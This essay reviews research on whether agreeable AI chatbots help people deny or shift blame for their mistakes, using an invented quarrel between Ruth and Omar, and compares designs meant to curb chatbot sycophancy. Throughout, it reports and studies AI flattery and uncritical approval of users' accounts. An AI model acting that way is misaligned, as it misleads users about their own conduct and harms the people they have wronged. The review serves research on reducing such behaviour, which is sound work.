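No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI advice affects escalation of commitment in people, which is the tendency to keep investing in a failing choice because of what has already been put into it. Researchers have instead looked for this tendency in AI models, as in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025). *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a classic problem about whether to invest in a project, with and without money already spent on it. All 2,000 of Jev's responses were against investing. But in the original wording, the money already spent raised the average probability Jev assigned to investing from 1% to 6 or 7%. A model like this might have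 a slight version of the human bias and still give sound advice.

People sometimes change their investment plans after hearing from an AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants whose ranking of some stocks differed most from the AI's tended to move furthest towards it (r = 0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation), even though they thought its advice less sound than other participants did. This may only be because people who start further away have more room to move. The participants also weren't trying to rescue a losing investment they had chosen.

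Researchers could repeat Staw's experiment and let people consult an approving, neutral or critical chatbot before they divide the second sum of money. They would need a large sample, given the recent failures to replicate Staw's main result.

An agreeable chatbot might also help people stick with a wrong choice just by answering the question they ask. Suppose Ruth decides she doesn't need a calendar and only has to concentrate harder, so she asks for tips on remembering things. Good tips would be accurate and free of flattery, but they would help her continue with the method that failed on Thursday.

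## Blaming the AI: responsibility passed to the adviser

Suppose the chatbot suggests giving Omar some space over the weekend, and Ruth does. By Monday he has told half the office that she never apologised. Ruth could justify herself by insisting that waiting was the considerate thing to do, which denies that she did anything wrong. Or she could offer an excuse, such as "I should have rung him, but the chatbot told me to wait," which admits a wrong but shifts the blame to her adviser.

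An approving chatbot encourages Ruth to think that waiting was right. If it convinces her, she has no blame to pass on, and may even want credit for her tact. She has a reason to blame the chatbot only once she can no longer believe she was right.

As a rough model, the blame a person accepts is

blame accepted = how wrong she thinks the act was × the share of it she thinks is hers.

Suppose a fair judge would rate Ruth's silence 8 out of 10 for wrongness and hold her entirely responsible. If she agrees with the 8 but assigns half the responsibility to the chatbot, she accepts 4 points of blame. She also accepts 4 if she takes full responsibility but rates the silence only 4 for wrongness. People don't do this calculation in their heads, but it shows how researchers can detect one kind of evasion and miss the other. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right or wrong they had been, so their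 results concern the wrongness rating and don't show whether anybody blamed the AI.

Questions about responsibility, by contrast, can miss denial, because someone who denies that anything went wrong will often still score as highly responsible. Ruth could fully agree that "the final responsibility for this decision lies with me", a statement from the measure that gave Ryu and colleagues an inconclusive result, while thinking that her decision was excellent. To distinguish denial from owning a mistake, researchers have to ask participants both how wrong the act was and how responsible they are for it, preferably after they have learned that it did some harm.

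The AI's role also matters. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan separate four roles in which a machine can influence people's ethics: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. An adviser recommends something and leaves the act to the person, a partner acts alongside her, and a delegate acts in her place. Ruth's chatbot is an adviser. Most research on passing blame to AI is about partners and delegates, which make easier scapegoats because they do some of the work.

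### Cadets with an AI's recommendation

The study closest to Ruth's case is *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), in which 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators on a simulated battlefield. Each cadet saw a radar grid showing 100 groups of ten allies and, in two thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but would probably also kill any allies within a few squares. In some rounds the cadets had no help, in some a system gave them information, and in others it recommended a decision, which they could ignore.

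The researchers measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing things through one's own actions, in two ways. For the explicit measure, cadets rated their own responsibility on a scale. For the implicit measure, they estimated the time between their keypress and its result. People tend to experience this gap as shorter when they act deliberately than when they are passive, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency. The implicit measure is harder to fake, because a cadet who wants to look conscientious can easily adjust a responsibility rating but wouldn't know which way to adjust an estimate in milliseconds.

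The team's later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets a similar task with an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. In the morally difficult rounds, the AI's input influenced their decisions. Cadets rated themselves less responsible when working with either AI, while the implicit measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult rounds.

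The two results come from different comparisons. The ratings fell when cadets had an AI compared with when they had none, whereas implicit agency rose in hard rounds compared with easy ones. So the results don't establish that working with an AI raised implicit agency, let alone that the cadets knew they were responsible and talked themselves out of it.

The lower ratings might have been accurate. If a recommendation changes what someone does, that person didn't make the decision entirely alone. The cadets also had no clear wrong to own up to, since allies could die whichever key they pressed.

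Obeying a person seems to have a more consistent effect. In *Only giving orders?*, people who could give someone electric shocks rated their responsibility at 89% on average when they chose freely and 41% when they received orders. Their time estimates were also longer under orders, so agency fell on both measures. Ruth was free to ignore the chatbot, so her situation was closer to the cadets'.

### A partner that might step in

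*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports a much-reported finding about "diffused responsibility" with virtual partners. Participants had to stop a circle growing on a screen before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a simple program shown as a smiling face, which stopped the circle on 30% of rounds, once it was already large.

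In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, participants rated their control at 63 out of 100 with Bobby and 69 alone (d = 0.28), even though the researchers counted only rounds in which participants had stopped the circle themselves. Their time estimates suggested the opposite, a stronger sense of control with Bobby. They judged the gap between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour to be 91% of its true length with Bobby and 98% alone.

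The second experiment, with 102 people, added rounds in which Bobby only watched. In those rounds, participants felt about as much in control (70) as when they were alone (72), and more than when Bobby could act (62). If a chatbot affects people the way Bobby did when he only watched, consulting it should not make Ruth feel less responsible. But Bobby never offered an opinion, as an adviser would.

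Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports that participants "consciously feel less responsible", but Le and colleagues asked only how much control people felt they had. Someone can feel little control over an outcome and still accept blame for it, as a driver might after going too fast and skidding on ice. The time estimates are also hard to interpret. Le and colleagues cite evidence that people experience the same shortening when one event causes another without anyone intending it, so a shorter estimate is weak evidence of unacknowledged guilt.

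### Handing over the choice

People use AI to get out of moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the wider German public and the United States. Participants chose between two real charities. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant.

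In the first experiment, 17% handed the choice to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, 28% handed it to the AI and 18% to a person. People who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Since people chose whether to delegate, this doesn't show that delegating made them feel less responsible. Those who cared least about the decision may have been the most likely to delegate it.

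The ratings of the AI's ability are better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned who could use the AI and whether the donation was real. People who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to another person rated it at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think people rated the AI more highly because they wanted a good reason to use it.

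The effect is small (d = 0.17), and even the higher rating is below the midpoint of the scale. It still suggests a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel. If Ruth doesn't want to ring Omar, she has a motive to believe that the chatbot understands friendship well. The same motive could also explain some of the reasons people gave in the first experiment. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second. People may have sincerely expected more from the AI, or they may have given the reason that sounded more respectable.

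In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) had participants divide $10 between themselves and a stranger who had no say, an experiment known as the dictator game. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others. In a comparison condition, an ordinary computer program did the same job, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of having a go-between.

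Participants with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so selfishness does not seem to explain the choice. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people find it most uncomfortable to keep the money and so gain most from sharing the responsibility. People who held ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it. These results look more like passing on blame than anything in the experiments on approval, and the AI gave no advice.

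People also seem to cheat more when they can keep their instructions vague. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a die-rolling task in which 95% of participants reported honestly when no machine was involved. About 75% stayed honest when they had to write the rules a machine would follow, but more than 84% cheated when they only had to set it a goal. A vague goal lets someone profit from a lie without asking for one. Ruth's opening question can be similarly vague. If she asks how to "handle things with Omar without making it a big deal", she has nearly asked for permission not to apologise, and can later say that the chatbot suggested not apologising.

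### People who take more of the blame

Other experiments found the reverse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful error, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. In all four, they assigned the human more responsibility when the other team member was an AI than when it was a colleague. People who imagined being on the team assigned themselves 48 points with an AI and 41 with a colleague in the first study, and 59 and 48 in the third.

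The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having little freedom to act otherwise, so they think the human should have stepped in. In the second study, people who saw the human as more autonomous also held that person more responsible. This supports the explanation, but perceived autonomy accounted for less than half of the effect.

People still went easier on themselves than on others. In the fourth study, when the teammate was an AI, they gave themselves 56 points but gave another employee in the same position 64. The gap was about the same when the teammate was human (45 and 55), so people seem to favour themselves whether the teammate they could blame is an AI or a person.

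These results may not conflict with the delegation experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues told all participants that an audit had already found the team at fault, so they could divide the blame but not deny it. The error was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by accepting blame for a loan they had never approved. In the dictator game, people had real money to gain by feeling less responsible, and Ruth's situation on Thursday night is more like theirs.

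### Whether an adviser that only agrees can be a scapegoat

Ruth forgot the lift before she asked the chatbot, so she can blame it only for what she did afterwards. Even then, an adviser that merely agrees is hard to blame. If she had already decided to wait until Monday and the chatbot called this a thoughtful plan, she would have waited anyway, and the transcript would show that the idea was hers.

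A better excuse would be that she had good reason to think she was right. If she said, "I asked, and it said I was being considerate," she would be claiming that she made a reasonable mistake, not that the chatbot made her do anything. This excuse works only if the chatbot seems to be a competent and neutral judge. She could therefore use its agreement first as evidence that she did nothing wrong and then, if Omar turns out to be badly hurt, as a reason to be forgiven for thinking so.

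Some of that excuse may be true. Ruth can own her mistake and still say that the chatbot contributed to it by praising a bad plan. But the chatbot had only the information she gave it. An honest account would be, "I asked a chatbot, I left out the two calls, and I took the answer I wanted."

One experiment suggests that people welcome advice partly because it relieves them of a hard choice. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the trolley problem, asking 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Among those who read advice from ChatGPT in favour of pushing, 70% said yes if the advice came with reasons and 77% if it didn't, which is not a reliable difference. When ChatGPT advised against it, 27% said yes with reasons and 23% without. Advice supposedly from a human moral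 adviser had much the same effect.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that people find reasons to respect it afterwards. As evidence, they report that people who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice thought it had less moral authority than the human adviser but rated identical advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). Part of this gap may arise because people who don't regard ChatGPT as an authority follow its advice only if they find it plausible, which would raise the average among followers. Among all participants, the gap was smaller (3.95 against 3.76).

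The researchers also didn't ask who was responsible, so relief is only a possible first step towards blaming the adviser. To test this directly, researchers could have people act with an AI's approval, on its instructions or without advice, tell them that somebody got hurt, and then ask how wrong the act was and how responsible they were for it. If approval mainly encourages people to deny that the act was wrong, it should lower their ratings of wrongness more than their ratings of responsibility.

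### How outsiders divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge stories in which a human and an AI both played a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the human and the AI were each to blame, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each.

| What happened in the story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
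|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack banks, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI told the human to hack banks, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to advice, and they give little support to the excuse "the AI told me to". Observers blamed a person who followed an AI's explicit instruction to commit a crime as much as a person who gave such an instruction. They also gave the AI a fair amount of blame, but this wasn't subtracted from the human's, because the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. When the AI had only set a harmless goal, observers blamed the human almost completely. Ruth's colleagues would probably put little blame on a chatbot that only approved of her plan, but hacking a bank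 is very different from putting off a phone call, and the stories didn't include a person who acted without any AI.

Studies that make people split a fixed total can give a different impression. In *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Those who read about an AI called Tony, which was described as able to make intentional decisions and fond of playing the guitar, assigned the AI more blame. Because the total was fixed, any extra blame for Tony had to reduce someone else's share. Companies that give their chatbots names and personalities may be making them more believable scapegoats, but this method can't show whether people would blame Ruth less or just be annoyed with both her and the chatbot.

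Observers can be more lenient towards people who let a machine make the decision. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment in which people gave less punishment for a bad result to decision makers who had delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. Ruth made her own decision, so she probably can't count on the same leniency.

Ruth might do better to blame the company that developed the chatbot. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the scenario, observers blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. If the company had trained Ruth's chatbot in a way that made it agree with people, her colleagues might accept that as part of the explanation. They would probably be less sympathetic if they knew she had told the chatbot that Omar never confirmed.

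## Conversation designs that ask users to judge their own conduct

The company behind Ruth's chatbot could warn her that it flatters people, train it to flatter less, or have it question her before it gives an opinion. Research on accountability is useful for comparing these designs. People seem to look hardest for their own faults when they expect to explain themselves, under their own names, to someone who will judge what they say and hasn't yet reached a verdict. They also need to know before they take a position that they will have to explain it. The table shows what each design adds to accountability and whether anyone has tried it with AI.

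| Design | What it adds to accountability | Tests with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Nothing, though it may make the verdict easier to foresee | On people, about their own disputes |
| Choice between chatbots | Nothing, since users can pick one that agrees | On people, about their own situations |
| Neutral or challenging replies | A judge that may disagree | On people, including about their own quarrels |
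| Turning assertions into questions | A judge that agrees less readily | On models only |
| Hearing the other person's account | A real audience that knows other facts | On ten couples, with no comparison group |
| Questions before any opinion | Having to explain before hearing a verdict | On people, about public policy |
| Questions about how the user made the choice | Accountability for the process | No known test |
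| Affirming an unrelated value | Nothing, but admitting fault may feel less threatening | No known test |
| Tasks that make users stop and think | Nothing, but users examine the AI's answer | On people, about work and decisions |
| Involving someone the user respects | A judge who knows the user and can check the facts | Interviews only |

### Warnings and a choice of chatbots

Some legislators want chatbots to carry warnings, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested such warnings in a June 2026 experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dispute with an approving chatbot. One group saw no banner. Each of the other three saw a banner with either a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might wrongly agree with them, or that warning plus a sentence about the harm this does.

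The table gives the difference between each group and the people who saw no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | Less than 0.08 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | Less than 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | Less than 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
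| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings reliably lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but none of the banners reliably changed how people judged themselves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

The experiment doesn't quite rule out a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest improvement that mattered, and that they would accept a null result only if the 95% confidence interval excluded it. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by that rule. For willingness to repair, the interval for the stronger warning excluded a 0.15 improvement, but the interval for the milder one narrowly included it. Even an improvement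 of 0.20 would be less than a third of the gap of about 0.64 that Cheng and colleagues found between people who had talked to approving and disapproving AIs.

Accountability research would predict that a warning label has a weak effect, because it lowers people's opinion of their audience without requiring them to explain anything. The warnings also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and the researchers suggest that approval may influence people through that feeling. They also suggest that a general warning doesn't seem personally relevant, just as people ignore health advice about risks they don't think they run. Cheng and colleagues also detected no effect from changing the tone or telling people that a reply came from an AI.

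A company could also let users choose between chatbots with different styles. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this with 500 American adults, who described a personal situation and then had three short exchanges each with an approving, a neutral and a challenging AI. The AIs appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the approving AI, compared with about a third expected by chance.

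People who chose the approving AI were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that theirs understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective. People apparently noticed a difference between comfort and objectivity, and most wanted comfort.

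This is evidence against using a menu of styles as a safeguard, since someone who picks an agreeable AI has largely determined the verdict. But the participants didn't know which AI was built to agree with them, and they were choosing a conversation partner rather than a judge. Ruth might choose differently if she wanted to know whether to ring Omar and the menu described one option as "takes your side". Also, 45% preferred one of the other two AIs after only three exchanges, so a less agreeable chatbot wouldn't necessarily drive everyone away.

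### Changing what the AI replies

Instructing a model to be less agreeable may have little effect. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed conversations between young adults and a GPT-4o agent that helped them reflect on their careers. The agent was instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third if we leave out brief remarks such as "Great". It challenged them in 1.2% of turns, about as often as under earlier instructions that didn't mention challenge. More than half of the participants completed all four sessions without being challenged.

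The agent was much better at following rules that anyone could check, such as a two-sentence limit, which 72% of its replies met. Newer models may follow instructions about manner better than GPT-4o did, but developers could also write checkable rules. "Be gently challenging" is hard to verify, whereas a program could easily count how often a chatbot asks what the other person did before it gives an opinion.

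Developers can also change how the model handles the user's message. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' answers shifted when a user leaned one way or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. In Ruth's case, the model would have to consider what it would say if she had written that Omar had every right to be furious.

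In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried turning the user's assertions into questions. They started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each one as a plain statement, as a belief ("I believe that...") and as a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with affirmative and negative versions. They sent these to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

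The models gave almost no sycophantic replies to questions. Replies to statements and beliefs scored an average of 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale. The models agreed more when the user sounded more certain, and more with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

The researchers then compared ways of reducing this. Their statistical model estimates how each method changes the odds that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy. The published estimates imply these reductions, compared with no special instruction:

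| Instruction | Reduction in the odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|
| Answer without being sycophantic | 46% |
| Turn the user's assertion into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Have a second model turn it into a question first | 81% |

Each reduction is 1 − e^(−b), where b is the drop in the model's estimate. In the second row, the estimate fell from 1.13 to 0.16, so b is 0.97 and the reduction is 62%.

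This would be easy to add to a chatbot, and users could do it themselves, but it may not help Ruth. She has already asked a question, "Was I wrong?", and the slant is in the story before it. Dubois and colleagues tested single sentences on general topics, so we don't know what a model would do with a long account of a quarrel. Rewriting also can't restore a fact that the user has left out. But in the version with one model, the reply begins by repeating the user's assertion as a question. If Ruth's chatbot began with "Did Omar need to confirm the time?", she might notice that she had taken the answer for granted. Nobody appears to have tested whether users react this way.

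A model that agrees less in general may still be lenient about quarrels. When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, it accepted the user's framing in 20% of replies, down from 50% by default. But it still cleared both parties of blame in 19% of the quarrels it heard from both sides, down from 25%.

All of these results are about models. The experiments on people used blunter methods, but they show that less agreeable replies can affect how people think. Ryu and colleagues' participants reported more open-minded thinking with an AI that raised both sides. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made political views slightly less extreme. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people felt less in the right after criticism than after approval. No published study appears to have tested whether the opposite-assumption method or rewriting assertions changes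 how people judge themselves.

### Hearing from the other person

A chatbot could ask Ruth to imagine Thursday from Omar's side. She might then feel that she understands him, but she could still be wrong. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues in which people judged others more accurately after asking for their perspective, but not after just imagining it. If the chatbot tells Ruth how Omar feels, that is also a guess, based on her account.

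Zhang and colleagues built a system that turns a text-message argument uploaded by a couple into a small pixel-art play, with thought bubbles showing what each partner may have been feeling. Each partner first corrects their own thoughts and then, separately, edits the guesses about the other person. They watch the play together only after both have finished. Cards then show where one partner's account of their feelings differs from what the other had assumed.

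The order came from early trials, where some partners who began by interpreting each other wrote down their own feelings instead. One explained, "I was writing what I felt, not what he felt." Keeping the two accounts separate until the end also stops one partner from adjusting their story to fit the other's.

This holds people more accountable than any chatbot's reply, because the reader was there and can contradict the writer. If Ruth and Omar used something like it, the two calls would come up. But an angry partner may have already reached a verdict, which can make people defensive or overly apologetic. Ten couples who tried the system described it as a way to step back from their argument without disengaging from it. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they judged themselves more fairly than they would have by talking.

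In interviews that Zhang and colleagues conducted beforehand, one woman described each partner consulting a separate AI as "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other." She said her partner's AI, which had only his side of the story, kept making the conflict worse.

### Questions before an opinion

The chatbot could ask Ruth questions that help her examine her account, instead of judging it. The best recent trial of such questioning is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,173 Americans each considered one of three policies, such as whether people should have to work to receive Medicaid. Some participants spent seven minutes talking to an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The AI kept its replies to two or three sentences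 and took no side. Others answered nearly the same questions in writing, without an AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three.

Before the discussion, 30.1% of the people the AI questioned had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The questioned group also reported more empathy for opponents than the writers did (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17). Their later discussions scored higher for quality than those of the video group (d = 0.31) and the writers (d = 0.27). The model that questioned participants also scored the discussions, but the researchers checked its scores against a second model's and, for a sample, against human judgements.

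The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed. When everyone was on the same side, discussion quality was similar whichever preparation people had done. By the end, the three preparation groups had changed their opinions by similar amounts, because the people who had watched the video caught up during the discussion. The AI's questions therefore seem to have given people some of the benefit of an argument before they had one. That could help someone like Ruth, who may never have the conversation with Omar.

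The result for writing alone suggests a risk in having Ruth put her account in a text box before the AI replies. The writers' views became slightly more extreme than those of the video group (d = 0.14), though this was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just significant. Yet the writers also rated their understanding of the policy lower.

The career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed compared a similar pair of formats. Participants who answered the questions in a plain survey finished slightly more committed to their career plans and slightly less doubtful than those who talked to the AI agent. In both trials, writing alone left people more settled than talking to an AI. Feeling settled is useful when choosing a career but could be harmful in a quarrel, if the user settles on the view that Omar should have confirmed.

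Writing might help more when the writer expects an audience, as it did in Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 experiment for people who expected to face a stranger and hadn't yet taken a stand. So the chatbot might ask Ruth to write for a particular person whose opinion she can't predict. No one seems to have tested this with an AI, and it may not work with an imaginary reader, because the students who graded their own essays became stricter only when they expected a real person to judge their explanation.

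The timing of the question also matters. In their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to take a minute to reflect on the AI's response, then write how they might feel and act afterwards. Approval still had large effects in those experiments, where participants who had been told they were right were reflecting on an approving reply.

Questions can also put pressure on users. The career agent often asked people to settle on one goal or plan, and asked again if they hesitated. Those who received the most demands to decide ended up with the most doubt, while praise had no detectable link to any outcome. Nepal and colleagues think the pressure is the most likely explanation for the agent's poorer results. But hesitation prompted more demands, so the doubt may have caused the demands. If pressure does have this effect, a chatbot that keeps asking Ruth exactly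 how much of the blame is hers might leave her more confused than one that lets her answer "I don't know yet".

Two other prompts have some support from research that didn't involve AI. The chatbot could ask how Ruth keeps track of her promises, although experiments on process accountability have had mixed results. Or, before asking about Thursday, it could invite her to write about something else she values, such as her relationship with her sister. Schumann's participants apologised more fully after a similar exercise. Neither prompt has been tested in conversations with AI about wrongdoing, and the second could backfire if the chatbot moved on from Ruth's sister to her reliability at work.

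### Making people examine the AI's answer

Another family of designs, called cognitive forcing, makes users think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before confirming the first one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice and found that people were less likely to accept wrong recommendations when they were forced to think than when they were only shown the AI's explanations. But people liked the most effective versions least, and the benefit went mainly to those who already enjoy effortful thinking.

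In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that first produced a plan. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and possibly worse. Users nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a designer relying on their ratings would have chosen the less effective question.

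An AI could also give counterarguments only when people need them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an AI that gave reasons against its own recommendation only when the user's trust was high. In those cases, overreliance fell by 10 to 23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8 to 20%. Showing counterarguments every time helped less, perhaps because people stop reading objections that always appear, and in one setting users did worse with them than without any.

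These experiments were about errors in the AI's work, which users had little reason to defend. In a quarrel, the AI's answer may be a reasonable conclusion from an incomplete story, and the user is the only one in the conversation who can fill in the rest. The question about assumptions would still suit Ruth. If the chatbot told her that Omar should have checked, then asked what that answer assumed about him, she might realise it assumed he hadn't tried to reach her. An objection could do the most good when she agrees at once and thanks the chatbot, but that is also when it would be hardest to raise, because she would least want to hear it.

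### Two answers to Ruth

The chatbot could answer Ruth's original message in two quite different ways. Both examples are invented, and nobody has tested either as a whole.

In the first design, the chatbot gives a verdict. It tells the user that it's horrible to realise you've let someone down, then says: "From what you've written, you promised Omar a lift and didn't come. A hard week helps explain that, but it was still your mistake. He could have checked the night before, though he had no reason to think you'd forget." It adds that it has heard only her side, and asks what Omar did when she didn't arrive.

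This answer approves of Ruth's feelings but not of the act. Isley and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do this if it decides on the verdict before the wording. The final question matters most, because it is the only part that could bring the two calls into the conversation. But by then Ruth has read that the mistake was hers, and she may prefer to argue about the calendar invitation that Omar never sent.

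In the second design, the chatbot asks for an account before it gives any opinion. It asks Ruth who knows both her and Omar and hasn't heard about what happened. She names her manager, and the chatbot suggests that she write an account for her manager to read, on the understanding that the manager may also talk to Omar. It then asks what she had said she would do, what Omar did while he was waiting, which parts of her account she knows and which she is guessing, and how she keeps track of promises. Finally, it asks what she thinks she owes Omar, and accepts an uncertain answer.

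Ruth can still lie, but she would now have to leave the calls out of her answer to a direct question, and the reader could find out. If she does mention them, the chatbot can point out that they weren't in her first message and say what difference they make. It should give its own opinion at this stage, because someone who asked "Was I wrong?" deserves an answer, and people may take silence as approval.

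The second design supplies more of the conditions that helped in the accountability experiments. But it is slower, and Ruth could close the app and ask a chatbot that answers straight away. The first design is probably better for someone who wants a quick opinion about a small matter, and the second for someone whose account has an obvious gap. Researchers could test the second design by counting how many facts in the other person's favour appear only in the second version of each user's account.

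### Someone the user respects

The second design depends on a real manager. An AI can ask Ruth good questions, but it can't run into Omar in the corridor, and an unfavorable judgment from it would do her little harm. It could help most by preparing her to speak to someone else.

Liu and Ishfaq asked young adults to design such a chatbot. In one scenario, a person in a conflict wants AI to help them steady themselves and decide how to respond, but not to take their side. Participants also imagined the AI supplying material to help others understand them. Liu and Ishfaq call this "AI in the loop of human relationships" and warn that it could leave users with all the work of maintaining those relationships. The designs are proposals from 17 interviews, and nobody has built and tested them.

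*ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes a system built for couples' conflicts. Users upload a conflict, mark their own negative behaviour, and practise other responses with a simulated partner. Having people mark their own behaviour is unusual and close to what Ruth needs. Three experts did the initial evaluation and thought the system realistic and useful for reflection. But their views are little evidence of whether users would mark their faults honestly.

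Rehearsing an apology with an AI is easier to defend than having the AI write it. The University of Guelph describes research by Scott Claessens and colleagues in which people tolerated AI help with technical tasks but judged others harshly for using it to write love letters and apologies. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher examined apologies between colleagues in three studies, reasoning that an apology may seem less authentic to a recipient who knows that AI helped with it. If Ruth's apology to Omar sounded like a customer-service email, he might reasonably wonder whether she had thought about him at all. A chatbot could instead ask Ruth what she wants Omar to know and let her write the apology herself.

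Whom Ruth talks to matters as much as how she prepares. A friend who always agrees with her adds little to what the chatbot already gave her. A manager who decides on promotions might frighten her into defending herself, as the sceptical board did to the insecure managers in Fox and Staw's experiment. The best person is probably someone she respects who knows Omar and has no power over her job.

### What challenge can cost

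Users may dislike an AI that challenges them. On five-point scales, Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default AI. The researchers had told the accuracy-first version to be respectful, so a polite tone may not be enough to avoid this reaction. They can't tell whether participants objected to the disagreement itself or to how the AI expressed it.

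Lower ratings don't necessarily mean people leave. Conversations with the accuracy-first version were no shorter, and in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people with the challenging AI were no more likely to drop out than the others. But those participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing and had no other chatbot to switch to in the study. A company has more reason to worry about losing users if they can switch to a rival's app.

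In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four AIs. The accuracy-first version led people to put in more effort, adding about 15 words on average compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were not measurably better. This gives a company little reason to expect users to notice better results from an AI that challenges them, though the tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit.

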